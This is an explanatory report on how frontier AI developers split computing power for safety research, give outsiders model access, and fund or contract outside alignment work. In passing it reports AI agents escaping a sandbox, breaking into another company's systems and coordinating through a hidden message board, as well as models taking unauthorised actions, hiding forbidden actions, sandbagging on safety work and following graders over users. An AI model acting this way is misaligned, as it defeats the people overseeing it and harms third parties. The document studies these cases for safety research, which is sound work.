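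Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool, which it divides among research, building models, serving customers and internal use. Its filing limits how much could have gone to paying customers, and Epoch AI has estimated the research share at both Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Developer and period | How it divided its spending on computing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters on research and development |
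| OpenAI, 2025 | About half on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% on research and development; at most 38% on paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% on paying customers |

The filing does not say how much went to safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft, reports that Anthropic acknowledges safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The best available figure, which the article cites from a September blog post by Anthropic, is that safety received 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development during one week in July. Safety's share was 12% within the part of that research driven by AI systems.

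The 6% is a share of research computing only. If research took between 60% and 70% of the whole pool, safety received about 4% of the pool. At Anthropic's second-quarter rate of spending, that 4% would cost about $220 million every three months, more than Resolution's entire grant.

One week in July is a small sample, and Anthropic relied on its staff's best efforts to label what each job was for. It is also unclear what counted as safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the computing as going to safety monitoring. If much of it went to checking the tens of thousands of AI agents that work at the company, the share for alignment research was well below 6%. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's proposal that all frontier developers track how much computing power they devote to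 AI research and development. Comparable figures from several companies over a full year would be far more informative.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. It formed a new team, Superalignment, to lead the work.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Other OpenAI teams continued to work on alignment, so some of the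 computing power may have gone to them.

The 20% pledge also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI finds that the company's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of the total two years later.

### Who should give up computing power for safety?

If a developer is to spend more on safety research, it has to take the computing power from somewhere. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare two sources: the computing that serves customers and the computing that makes models more capable. The model covers a period of 18 months in which AI advances from automating the work of programmers to surpassing top experts in every field. It starts from this division:

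capability research (50%) + safety research (5%) + customers (45%) = 100%

The 5% is an assumption, not a measurement of any developer's spending. It makes safety about 9% of all research computing, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported for its July week. The model therefore starts with a developer that devotes a somewhat larger share of its research computing to safety than Anthropic seems to have done.

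The speed of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so a developer that halves the share it devotes to capabilities progresses at 71% of its former speed at any given moment. The developer's total computing power doubles every six months, which offsets some of the slowdown, so it finishes only 4.1 months late.

Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later stage:

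speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

monthly danger = (danger from running the current model + danger from advancing to the next) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The first ½ in the learning formula represents lessons that need no dedicated computing power, such as those from watching models in use. The square root gives extra computing power diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of it to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Because safety knowledge accumulates, early work protects more of the period than late work.

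In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 75% with no extra safety research. He takes this number from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. He then models a shift of computing power from customers to safety research that reduces the value of customers' service by 11.5%. Customers' share of computing power falls from 45% to 35%, safety's share rises to nearly 15%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%, or to 51% if the developer concentrates the extra safety work near the beginning.

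Taking the computing power from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives. But customers then wait longer for the finished model. They lose more by waiting if much of the computing power used for capability research can go straight to them once that work is done. In Gan's main case, the two options are equally good when customers receive 63.5% of computing power after the work is finished, and taking computing power from customers is better when they receive more than that.

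Anthropic's accounts suggest taking computing power for alignment research from capability research. This delays a developer less when research already uses a large share of its computing, and Gan finds that above 64%, capability research is the source that causes less delay, whatever happens afterwards. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in early 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But some of that served free users and the company's own staff, so the research share could still be below 64%.

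The answer also depends heavily on how Gan values customer service. He assumes that each extra unit of computing power is worth less to customers than the last. If that value fell more steeply, taking computing power from capability research would sacrifice less than taking it from customers in every case he considers. If the value did not fall at all, the break-even point would drop to 36.5%, and taking computing power from customers would sacrifice less even if they gained nothing from the freed computing power. Safety research that also makes models more capable causes less delay, which affects the answer too.

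The model is more useful for showing which facts a regulator would need than for recommending a particular share. It also assumes that one developer does all the safety research itself. If outsiders could learn as much from the same computing power, the developer could give them some of it without changing the calculation. Whether they could learn as much depends partly on what they are allowed to do with the AI models.

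### Levels of model access

An outsider with plenty of money can rent computing power, but can't rent a developer's unreleased model or the records of how the company trained it. Access comes in degrees, and each one permits experiments that the others do not:

| What the researcher can do | Experiments this permits | Who can do it with frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries to a released model and read its answers | Benchmarks, red-teaming, tests of how a model behaves when it could cheat | Anyone who accepts the developer's terms and pays for heavy use |
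| See the model's full reasoning, remove its safeguards or test it before release | Measuring what it could do for an attacker; checking whether its reasoning matches its answers | Evaluators and government institutes that the developer selects |
| Retrain the model | Giving it a fault on purpose and trying to remove it; bringing out abilities it does not normally display | Customers, for some models and only by methods the developer offers |
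| Read and alter its internal activity | Interpretability; looking for signs of deception and changing them to see whether behaviour changes | Mainly the developer's own staff |
| Study training records, earlier versions, agents' logs and staff accounts | Finding out when a behaviour began, what caused an incident or how fast progress is | The developer's staff and a few invited groups |

Suppose researchers suspect that a model deliberately does poor work on safety problems. With queries alone, they can compare its performance on safety tasks with its performance on similar tasks in other subjects. If it does worse on safety, it may be holding back or it may be less capable at that work. Retraining it on a few good solutions would help to distinguish the two, because a model that improves at once probably had the ability already. If researchers could also read and alter its internal activity,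 they could look for a pattern that appears when it holds back, suppress that pattern and see whether its work improves. With earlier versions of the model, they could see when in training the behaviour appeared, and with the training records they might learn why.

Developers gave a few groups unusually deep access in 2026. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company gave METR unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. Anthropic supplied the data over about 11 weeks, and METR used it to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could also confidently rule out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, which it could not have done by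 querying a released model, however many times.

Other researchers can't easily check the result because Anthropic redacted much of the report. McCandlish acknowledged this drawback but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up too. METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that developers give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research.

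Redwood Research and METR had shorter access to OpenAI. In July some of OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment where they were supposed to work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, which outsiders could hardly have discovered by testing the released model.

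Longer arrangements, such as Apollo Research's disputed stay at OpenAI, are beginning. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. In each case the developer chose the visitors and set the terms. Tallinn is trying to open another route to access through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier developers. The companies would still have to agree to these inspections.

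### How far open-weight models fill the gap

Anyone with enough hardware can do most of the experiments in the table on an open-weight model without permission. Researchers without the hardware can sometimes use someone else's. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers study their internal activity remotely. Schmidt Sciences is running an interpretability competition with it, in which teams attack and defend.

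Most companies that publish a model's weights do not publish its training data or the versions saved during training. Researchers who find a suspicious pattern in such a model may therefore be unable to trace where it came from. They can add a fault themselves and study how it develops, but a fault added on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

The other gap is in ability. Being some months behind the frontier matters little for studying questions such as how a model stores facts, but it matters much more for studying scheming, since a model may need considerable skill before it can plan around its overseers. Each month of lag also now means a larger difference in ability than it used to. According to METR, Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. At that pace, an open-weight model six months behind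 Anthropic's best lags by about as much progress as a model a year behind did before.

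## Why do developers send research outside while its methods are immature?

Frontier developers have the best models and the most computing power, so it is not obvious why they would pay others to do alignment research, especially research that may never produce anything usable. OpenAI gave an unusually full explanation in February 2026, when it announced its $7.5 million grant to UK AISI's Alignment Project.

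Developers send research outside partly because some of it doesn't require their models or computing power. OpenAI argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power. It puts much of its own effort into methods that can keep pace as models improve, and releases models gradually so that problems show up early. But it also wrote that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". The Alignment Project funds work in economics, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve. A mathematician can, for example, prove a theorem about debates between AI systems without access to an unreleased model.

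OpenAI's other reason is that nobody knows which approaches will last. Progress towards AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, and today's main methods may stop working on more capable systems. A developer that had relied entirely on those methods would then have no alternative. The company therefore wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work, which could succeed even if OpenAI's own approach fails.

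The grant came to about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's president put the company's computing spending at $50 billion a year, which works out to the amount of the grant about every 80 minutes. A sum this small is weak evidence that OpenAI places much value on outside ideas, and the company may have given it partly to earn goodwill, though the reasoning behind the grant could still be sound.

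### The value of uncorrelated attempts

Suppose a funder supports ten approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the funder can calculate how likely it is that at least one succeeds:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 65%

If all ten rely on the same assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do, they all succeed or fail together, depending on whether the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is then 10%, the same as for a single approach.

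A developer in that position would gain nothing from an eleventh project of the same kind. An independent project with a 5% chance of working would raise the chance that at least one project works from 10% to 14.5%. A funder can therefore have good reason to back an idea that looks weaker than its own, as long as the two would fail for different reasons.

Real approaches fall between these extremes. If there is an even chance that all ten depend on one assumption, the figure is 38%. Paying outsiders doesn't guarantee independence either, because an outside project can easily share the assumptions that the funder wanted to hedge against. Google DeepMind's staff contributed to many conference papers that other organisations led, and some fellows learn the subject from mentors who work for the developers.

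### When a firm should take over

The arithmetic would equally support ten separate teams inside OpenAI, so some of the work belongs elsewhere only if outside researchers can be offered something that a company can't offer its own staff. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) argue that this is a believable promise to leave them alone. They were thinking mainly of drug research, but their model applies to any long line of work that produces value only at the end.

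In the model, research proceeds in stages. Each stage has to succeed before the next can begin, and only the last one yields a product of value V. When scientists start a stage, they find out whether they prefer the useful work, which could move the project forward, or some other puzzle. They prefer the useful work with probability α. If they do the useful work, the stage succeeds with probability p.

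A university lets its scientists choose. A firm can order them to do the useful work, and scientists who would have preferred the puzzle then suffer a loss that they value at z. Nobody knows beforehand which scientists this will affect, so the firm has to pay everyone for the risk:

university wage = R

firm wage = R + (1 − α) × z

R is what a scientist could earn in another occupation. With one scientist at each stage, the value of a stage depends on where it takes place:

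value in a firm = p × (value of the next stage) − firm wage

value in a university = α × p × (value of the next stage) − university wage

The firm gets the useful work done every time but pays more for it. Subtracting one line from the other and cancelling (1 − α) leaves a simple rule, which is that the firm is the better place when

p × (value of the next stage) > z

An example project has six stages, with p = 0.5, V = 100, z = 4 and α = 0.5. With these values, the university scientist costs nothing (R = 0) and the firm pays a wage of 2. The calculation works backwards from the last stage because each stage's value comes only from what follows it.

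| Stage | p × value of the next stage | Value in a firm | Value in a university | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 48 | 25 | Firm |
| 5 | 24 | 22 | 12 | Firm |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 5.5 | Firm |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | Firm |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.63 | University |
| 1 | 0.31 | −1.69 | 0.16 | University |

A firm would lose money on either of the first two stages, because the product is still so far off that the chance of reaching it is too small to justify the wage. A firm that did all six stages itself would expect to lose 2.4. If a university does the first two, the project is worth 0.16, a small gain but enough to justify starting.

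Taking over too soon does more damage when managers can choose how many scientists to hire. In an eight-stage example, Aghion and colleagues find that a firm should take over after the third stage, which gives the project a 7.8% chance of producing a product. Taking over after the first stage lowers that chance to 4.4%. At the wages it has to pay, the firm then hires only about two scientists for the second stage, where a university would have used many more.

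The puzzles that scientists prefer may also lead to valuable new research. Suppose that in the six-stage example they have a 20% chance of opening up five new lines of research, each worth 0.63, the same as the original project at its second stage. A firm would ignore these lines, because at its wages they lose money. A university would gain 0.63 on average whenever its scientists followed their own interests. The firm should now take over only when p × (value of the next stage) exceeds 4.63, so the third stage, at 4.5, moves to the university.

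Research in a firm should therefore produce a narrower range of follow-up ideas. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed start-ups in which only one changed its main line of business, but they consider this evidence only suggestive. Economists later tested the idea on research that used genetically engineered mice.

### How well alignment research fits

The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Aghion and colleagues rely on the economist Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found a salary gap of roughly 20% to 30%. That gap alone doesn't make the university cheaper. Suppose a university pays 100 and a firm pays 125. If the university scientist does the useful work half the time and the firm's scientist does it all the time, a year of useful work costs 200 at the university and 125 at the firm. At these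 salaries, the university is cheaper only if its scientists choose the useful work more than 80% of the time.

The six-stage example avoids this problem by assuming that university scientists cost nothing. Aghion and colleagues note that this assumption can represent research that somebody would fund regardless of its commercial value. A developer that supports outside alignment research is often in this position. For example, the other backers of the Alignment Project put in nearly four pounds for every pound OpenAI gave.

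Stern's figure may also understate what freedom is worth, because it comes from people willing to consider both kinds of job, and some scientists would not work for a firm at any wage. In alignment, these include researchers who object to frontier developers on principle, so a developer that wants their ideas has to support them somewhere else.

The economic model fits alignment research less well when it comes to access to AI models. In the economic model, a scientist who does the useful work is equally likely to succeed anywhere, but an alignment researcher outside a developer may be unable to retrain or inspect the AI model that matters. If this cut an outsider's chance of success at the second stage from 50% to 5%, the value of that stage would fall from 0.63 to 0.06, and the work would not be worth doing even at a very low wage. The firm would still lose money on it too, so nobody would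 do it. A developer can avoid this by lending outsiders a model or some computing power, which may help them more than a larger grant would.

The size of the final prize matters even more. If V were 1,000 instead of 100, all six stages would belong in the firm. A method that made a much more capable model safe to sell could be worth billions to a company like Anthropic, making a researcher's salary trivial by comparison. By this reasoning, developers should hire people even for very early alignment research.

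However, a developer can't collect the whole value of a successful method. Rivals can copy it once it is public, and if it prevents a catastrophe, most of the people it protects will have paid the developer nothing. Suppose the developer can capture only a quarter of the value, so that V is 25 to it. It would then make money only on the last two stages and would leave the first four to others. Nobody knows whether the large value of a successful method or the inability to capture all of it influences developers more.

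Economists have long argued that the public should fund basic research because whoever does it can't capture all the benefits. This explains why governments and philanthropists pay for most outside alignment work. But as Aghion and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why the work should be done in a university rather than a subsidised company.

The version of the model closest to OpenAI's reasoning doesn't involve wages. In a working paper with the same title, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2005) assume that a problem can be approached in two ways, one conventional and one unfamiliar, and that only the scientists can tell which is right. Managers understand the conventional approach well enough to interfere with it. Their interference makes success more likely when that approach is right but makes the job unpleasant, and they can't credibly promise to hold back. Scientists at the firm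 therefore choose the unfamiliar approach whether or not it is right. Because managers learn nothing from this choice, they impose the conventional approach on everyone.

University scientists are free to choose the approach they believe in, and a firm that takes over later can see which one they chose. Suppose the right approach has a 50% chance of success at each of two stages, or 60% if it is the conventional one and managers run it their way, while the wrong approach has a 10% chance at each stage. If managers think the conventional approach is 60% likely to be right, the project has a 22% chance of success when the firm does both stages and a 28% chance when a university does the first. Starting at a university is better unless managers are more than 80% sure that the conventional approach is right.

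A developer that does not know which alignment methods will last can learn only a limited amount from watching what alignment researchers choose to study. Relying on their choices assumes that scientists know which approach is right, but these researchers disagree with one another, and some choose their subjects because grants are available.

### Who can judge the work?

All these calculations assume that the developer can tell when a stage has succeeded. This is often the hardest part of alignment research, and the difficulty undermines the case for diversification. The 65% in the earlier example is the chance that at least one of ten approaches works, not the chance that the developer picks one that does. A developer that chose among the ten at random would be right 10% of the time, so it would gain nothing by funding more than one. If it had a test that passed 90% of the approaches that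 work and 20% of those that don't, and picked at random from those that passed, it would end up with a working approach 32% of the time.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that the buyer's ignorance is the main obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work. Wentworth was writing about AI systems, but his argument applies to any buyer and seller. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client knows too little to understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who pay for intellectual work they could not do themselves are normally in the client's position. The expert may misunderstand what they want, or may give them something that looks right and hide its faults.

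Jonathan Paulson replied in a comment on the post that people buy such work all the time, because checking that a job was done properly is often easier than doing it. No single person at Apple could design an entire iPhone. He added that the people who would use new alignment ideas are AI researchers and engineers, who routinely assess papers from other laboratories.

Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually works for other reasons. The buyer could have done the work themselves, the product is standardised, or other experts can recognise bad work even though the buyer can't. For instance, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but doctors have some idea of which treatments should work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic tank business, paid for a simple app to track his customers and got a slow, faulty one. Another commenter objected that a buyer can notice that an app is slow without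 knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle would have needed to know some programming to choose a good developer. He expected problems by default, though more often a mediocre result than a complete failure.

The commenter DirectedEvolution suggested a condition that covers most of these cases. A buyer without expertise can safely offer a reward when the result is easy to check, the reward is large enough and somebody can do the job. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a Moon landing without understanding rockets, because everyone would have seen whether the astronauts came back. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine in the same way, because doctors in his time had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked.

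Frontier developers know far more than the client in the sketch. OpenAI and Anthropic employ alignment researchers who could have done much of the work these companies pay outsiders to do. But that work is also the most likely to rest on the companies' own assumptions. OpenAI has the most to gain from a cryptographer whose ideas are unfamiliar to its staff, but those are the ideas its staff are least able to judge.

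How serious this is depends on the type of research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is much more optimistic about evaluating work that researchers can check through experiments or formal proofs than about evaluating conceptual work, such as an argument about how a future system might deceive its overseers. In a related essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he adds that evaluation problems also slow down research that makes AI more capable, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. A reader of the essay argued that a company can eventually judge capability research by its revenue and try again if it fails, while alignment research depends on human judgement that may be wrong, and some failures may be permanent.

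Keeping the research inside the company doesn't help an executive tell whether an oversight method will work on a future model. The inventor's colleagues do have more evidence to judge by, because they see failed experiments and rough notes that an outsider would leave out of a finished paper.

### Why grants suit immature methods better than contracts

A contract for a specified result needs a test that both sides accept, and an immature method has no such test. If a developer put a test in the contract anyway, the contractor would aim to pass that test. Chen and colleagues made gains on a single alignment benchmark that did not carry over to others. A contractor whose fee depended on that benchmark would have had little reason to check whether they did.

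A grant pays for a capable person's time on a broad question. The funder still has to judge the applicant's record and plan, but specialists can judge these more confidently than they can predict whether a finished method will work on models that don't exist yet. OpenAI delegated even this judgment, relying, in Wentworth's terms, on experts to judge other experts. One of its reasons for choosing the Alignment Project was that UK AISI already had a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed.

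Fellowships let a developer follow the research it funds more closely. A mentor who regularly meets with a fellow hears about failed experiments and can usually do similar work, so the developer is much better informed than Wentworth's uncle was. If the project produces nothing, the developer still learns whether the fellow is worth hiring.

Aghion and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about bonuses by a different argument. Suppose that in the six-stage example, scientists who dislike the useful work are equally likely to need 1 or 7 in extra pay to do it, so the average is still 4. With a bonus of 1, those who need only 1 do the useful work, as do the scientists who prefer it anyway. The useful work then gets done 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the bonus costs 0.75 on average. At the third stage, this makes the university slightly better than the firm, with a value of 2.6 against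 2.5.

To get the useful work done every time, the university would have to pay everyone a bonus of 7, whereas a firm could employ the same scientist for 2. A developer that needs one particular result should therefore hire someone to produce it. For outside work, a modest incentive can make sense, such as a call for proposals on a chosen subject.

Contracts and prizes can still suit the parts of alignment research that are easy to check. A funder could pay for a proof of a well-defined mathematical conjecture, or for a lower rate of cheating on several tests the researcher has not seen. When research is harder to check, grants make it easier to pay for useful work but don't ensure that the work is useful. If reviewers share a mistaken idea of what good alignment research looks like, they will fund work that fits it. Aghion and colleagues raise a similar worry about rewarding scientists for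 citations, which might lead them towards useful projects or only create fads.

### Do maturing methods move inside?

If the economic model describes alignment research well, developers should take over a method as it becomes useful. Interpretability is a good test because within a few years it went from confusing results to tools that a developer uses every day.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the confusion in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron in a model for each concept. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, where one pair firing together might mean "cat" and another pair "chair". But by 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model were getting different results, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at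 tasks such as lie detection.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would instead choose practical problems on which it could measure its progress. In a companion post, the team recommended work on probes, which are detectors that need little extra compute because they reuse calculations the model is already making. It also suggested judging new tools by whether people other than interpretability researchers use them in real products.

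Anthropic made a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had spent most of its history trying to understand neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic has built monitors for its deployed models from tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

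*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, developed at Anthropic. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt snapshot match the original. This gives researchers a score they can try to improve, but a close match does not prove that the description is accurate. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so.

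This supports the prediction only in part. Anthropic's interpretability research was already inside the company, so what changed was its direction. Aghion and colleagues allow for firms that give scientists some freedom, such as the day a week that Google apparently let certain employees spend on their own projects. Managers have to make an effort to learn enough about a project to direct it, and what they gain by doing so is

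(1 − α) × p × (value of the next stage)

In the six-stage example, this is 2.25 at the third stage and 25 at the last. It can therefore make sense for a firm to leave a research team alone for years and then steer it firmly once the team's tools begin to work.

Urgency may explain the change just as well as maturity does. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. He also mentions the need to investigate recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic might have redirected the team for these reasons even if the team's methods had barely improved.

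Exploratory work has continued elsewhere. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that models are much easier to read neuron by neuron than most of the field had believed. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), some OpenAI employees called this a historic advance, while several interpretability specialists thought it was merely fine. Mowshowitz considered it important but saw no sign that interpretability was close to a solution. Cammarata was pursuing the kind of basic understanding that both developers had made less of a priority, but at a company rather than a university.

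OpenAI's interest in Goodfire fits the economic model better. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. The sale would have given a developer control of an outside group just as the group's methods were becoming valuable.

Work also moves from developers to newcomers. Anthropic's team invented the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows what concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version from a project Kola Ayonrinde led in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The original averages measurements from many places in a text, some of them very noisy. The new version learns to discard most of the noise and can directly replace the original. Anthropic therefore gave a fellow the task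 of improving a tool that already worked, whereas the simple form of the prediction implies that permanent staff would do it.

### Testing that developers send outside

Testing is the main exception to the prediction. Many tests of what a model can do, or how it behaves when it could cheat, are mature enough for a developer's own staff to run. Developers still ask outsiders to run them because people have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product.

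In July and August 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company was analysing the incidents itself and planned to work with METR on an independent review. METR might notice something Anthropic's staff had missed, but its conclusions would be valuable even if they matched Anthropic's, because METR has less reason to excuse the company.

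Outside review can be more reliable than internal review even when its test is no more advanced. Suppose 10% of new models are unsafe, and safe models always pass review. If a company's own reviewers are under pressure and pass half of the unsafe models, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being unsafe. If equally skilled outside reviewers pass only a tenth of the unsafe models, the chance is about 1%.

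OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups in November 2026 include work of this kind. METR will check OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, and Transluce, a nonprofit, will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its part looks much like contract work. OpenAI seems to be buying Goodfire's skill more than its independence.

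Developers can expand their own safety teams and invite outside testers at the same time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to projects such as alignment, security and monitoring. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring independent testing and giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Additional staff can make the company's models safer, but they can't give the public independent evidence of that safety.

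Outside researchers working with immature methods need to be able to choose their own questions. Outside evaluators can accept questions from the developer but must be free to publish answers it doesn't like. In both cases the developer has to give up some control, which it may be tempted to take back once it sees what the outsiders are finding.

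## What forms does outsourced work take, and who controls it?

Developers give up different amounts of control depending on how they involve outsiders. A company that pays into a shared fund lets other people decide which researchers get the money. A company that hires contractors to rate its model's answers decides nearly everything itself. The main arrangements in 2026 compare as follows:

| Form | Who chooses the problem? | What access does the outsider get? | Who may publish? | Who pays? |
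|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled grants | The applicant proposes it, and the fund decides whether to support it | Money and sometimes computing power | Normally the researcher | Governments, philanthropists and companies |
| Research credits | The applicant, often from topics the company suggests | Free use of the company's service | Normally the researcher | The company, in kind |
| Joint studies | Both sides | Versions of a model that nobody else can use | Both sides together | Often each side pays its own staff |
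| Third-party evaluation | Both sides agree on the scope | Models, internal data and interviews | The evaluator, after redactions and sometimes only with the developer's approval | Donors or the developer |
| Embedded evaluation | The evaluator, within agreed areas | Close to an employee's | The evaluator, after redactions; newer evaluators may need approval | Donors or the developer |
| Data contracting | The developer | Only what the task requires | The developer | The developer |

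These are typical terms, and exceptions are hard to spot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each outsider who sees non-public information, and that the public rarely sees those contracts.

### Grants and credits

The Alignment Project, the UK AISI fund that got about a fifth of its money from OpenAI, leaves outside researchers the most freedom. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects in eight countries won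 grants.

About 1 in 13 applicants succeeded, including nearly 6 in 10 of those shortlisted. UK AISI rejected about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants in its own first screening, so its staff had more influence than the expert reviewers over what the fund supports.

The winners chose their own problems, and many of them work far from mainstream AI research. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget about its users. Two Stanford researchers are testing a way of training models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the results of training easier to predict. The 60 projects would receive an average of £450,000 each if the whole £27 million went to them, but the true average is probably lower because UK AISI planned to open a second round in the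 summer of 2026.

Four technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) back the fund but do not select its projects. Some of the fund's advisers, however, have ties to AI developers or grant recipients. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, as members of the advisory board. Yoshua Bengio, also a member, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The advisers may have had no say in individual awards, because the expert reviewers and the moderation board assessed the full proposals. The field is so small that a fund would struggle to find qualified advisers if it excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant or a developer.

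Companies can support outside research with credits for their own services, which are simpler to give than cash grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining AI models, to do safety research on open-weight models. The company suggests topics but deliberately left the list incomplete. One suggestion is to train a model in defensive cybersecurity skills, such as finding and fixing weaknesses, then measure how much better it has become at attacking.

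Credits influence research even when applicants can choose any topic. Researchers can spend them only on Tinker, so they help someone who needs to retrain a model but are useless to a theorist, and they can't pay anyone's salary. Thinking Machines had just released its own open-weight models, and several of the topics it suggested are about making such models safer to release. The company therefore stands to benefit directly from the research, as does anyone else who publishes a model's weights.

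### Joint studies

Some experiments need versions of a model that outsiders cannot buy. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published one such study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever is grading it. They took versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another.

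Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards long answers but its users prefer short ones. If it still writes long answers, it is following the grader. Later versions of o3 followed the grader more often than earlier ones, which suggests that training strengthened this tendency.

Researchers could not have learned this from the released model, because they needed to compare stages of training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, that signs of scheming can increase partway through training and then disappear, for example because the model has learned to describe its reasoning in innocent terms. Tests of the final version alone could miss the scheming.

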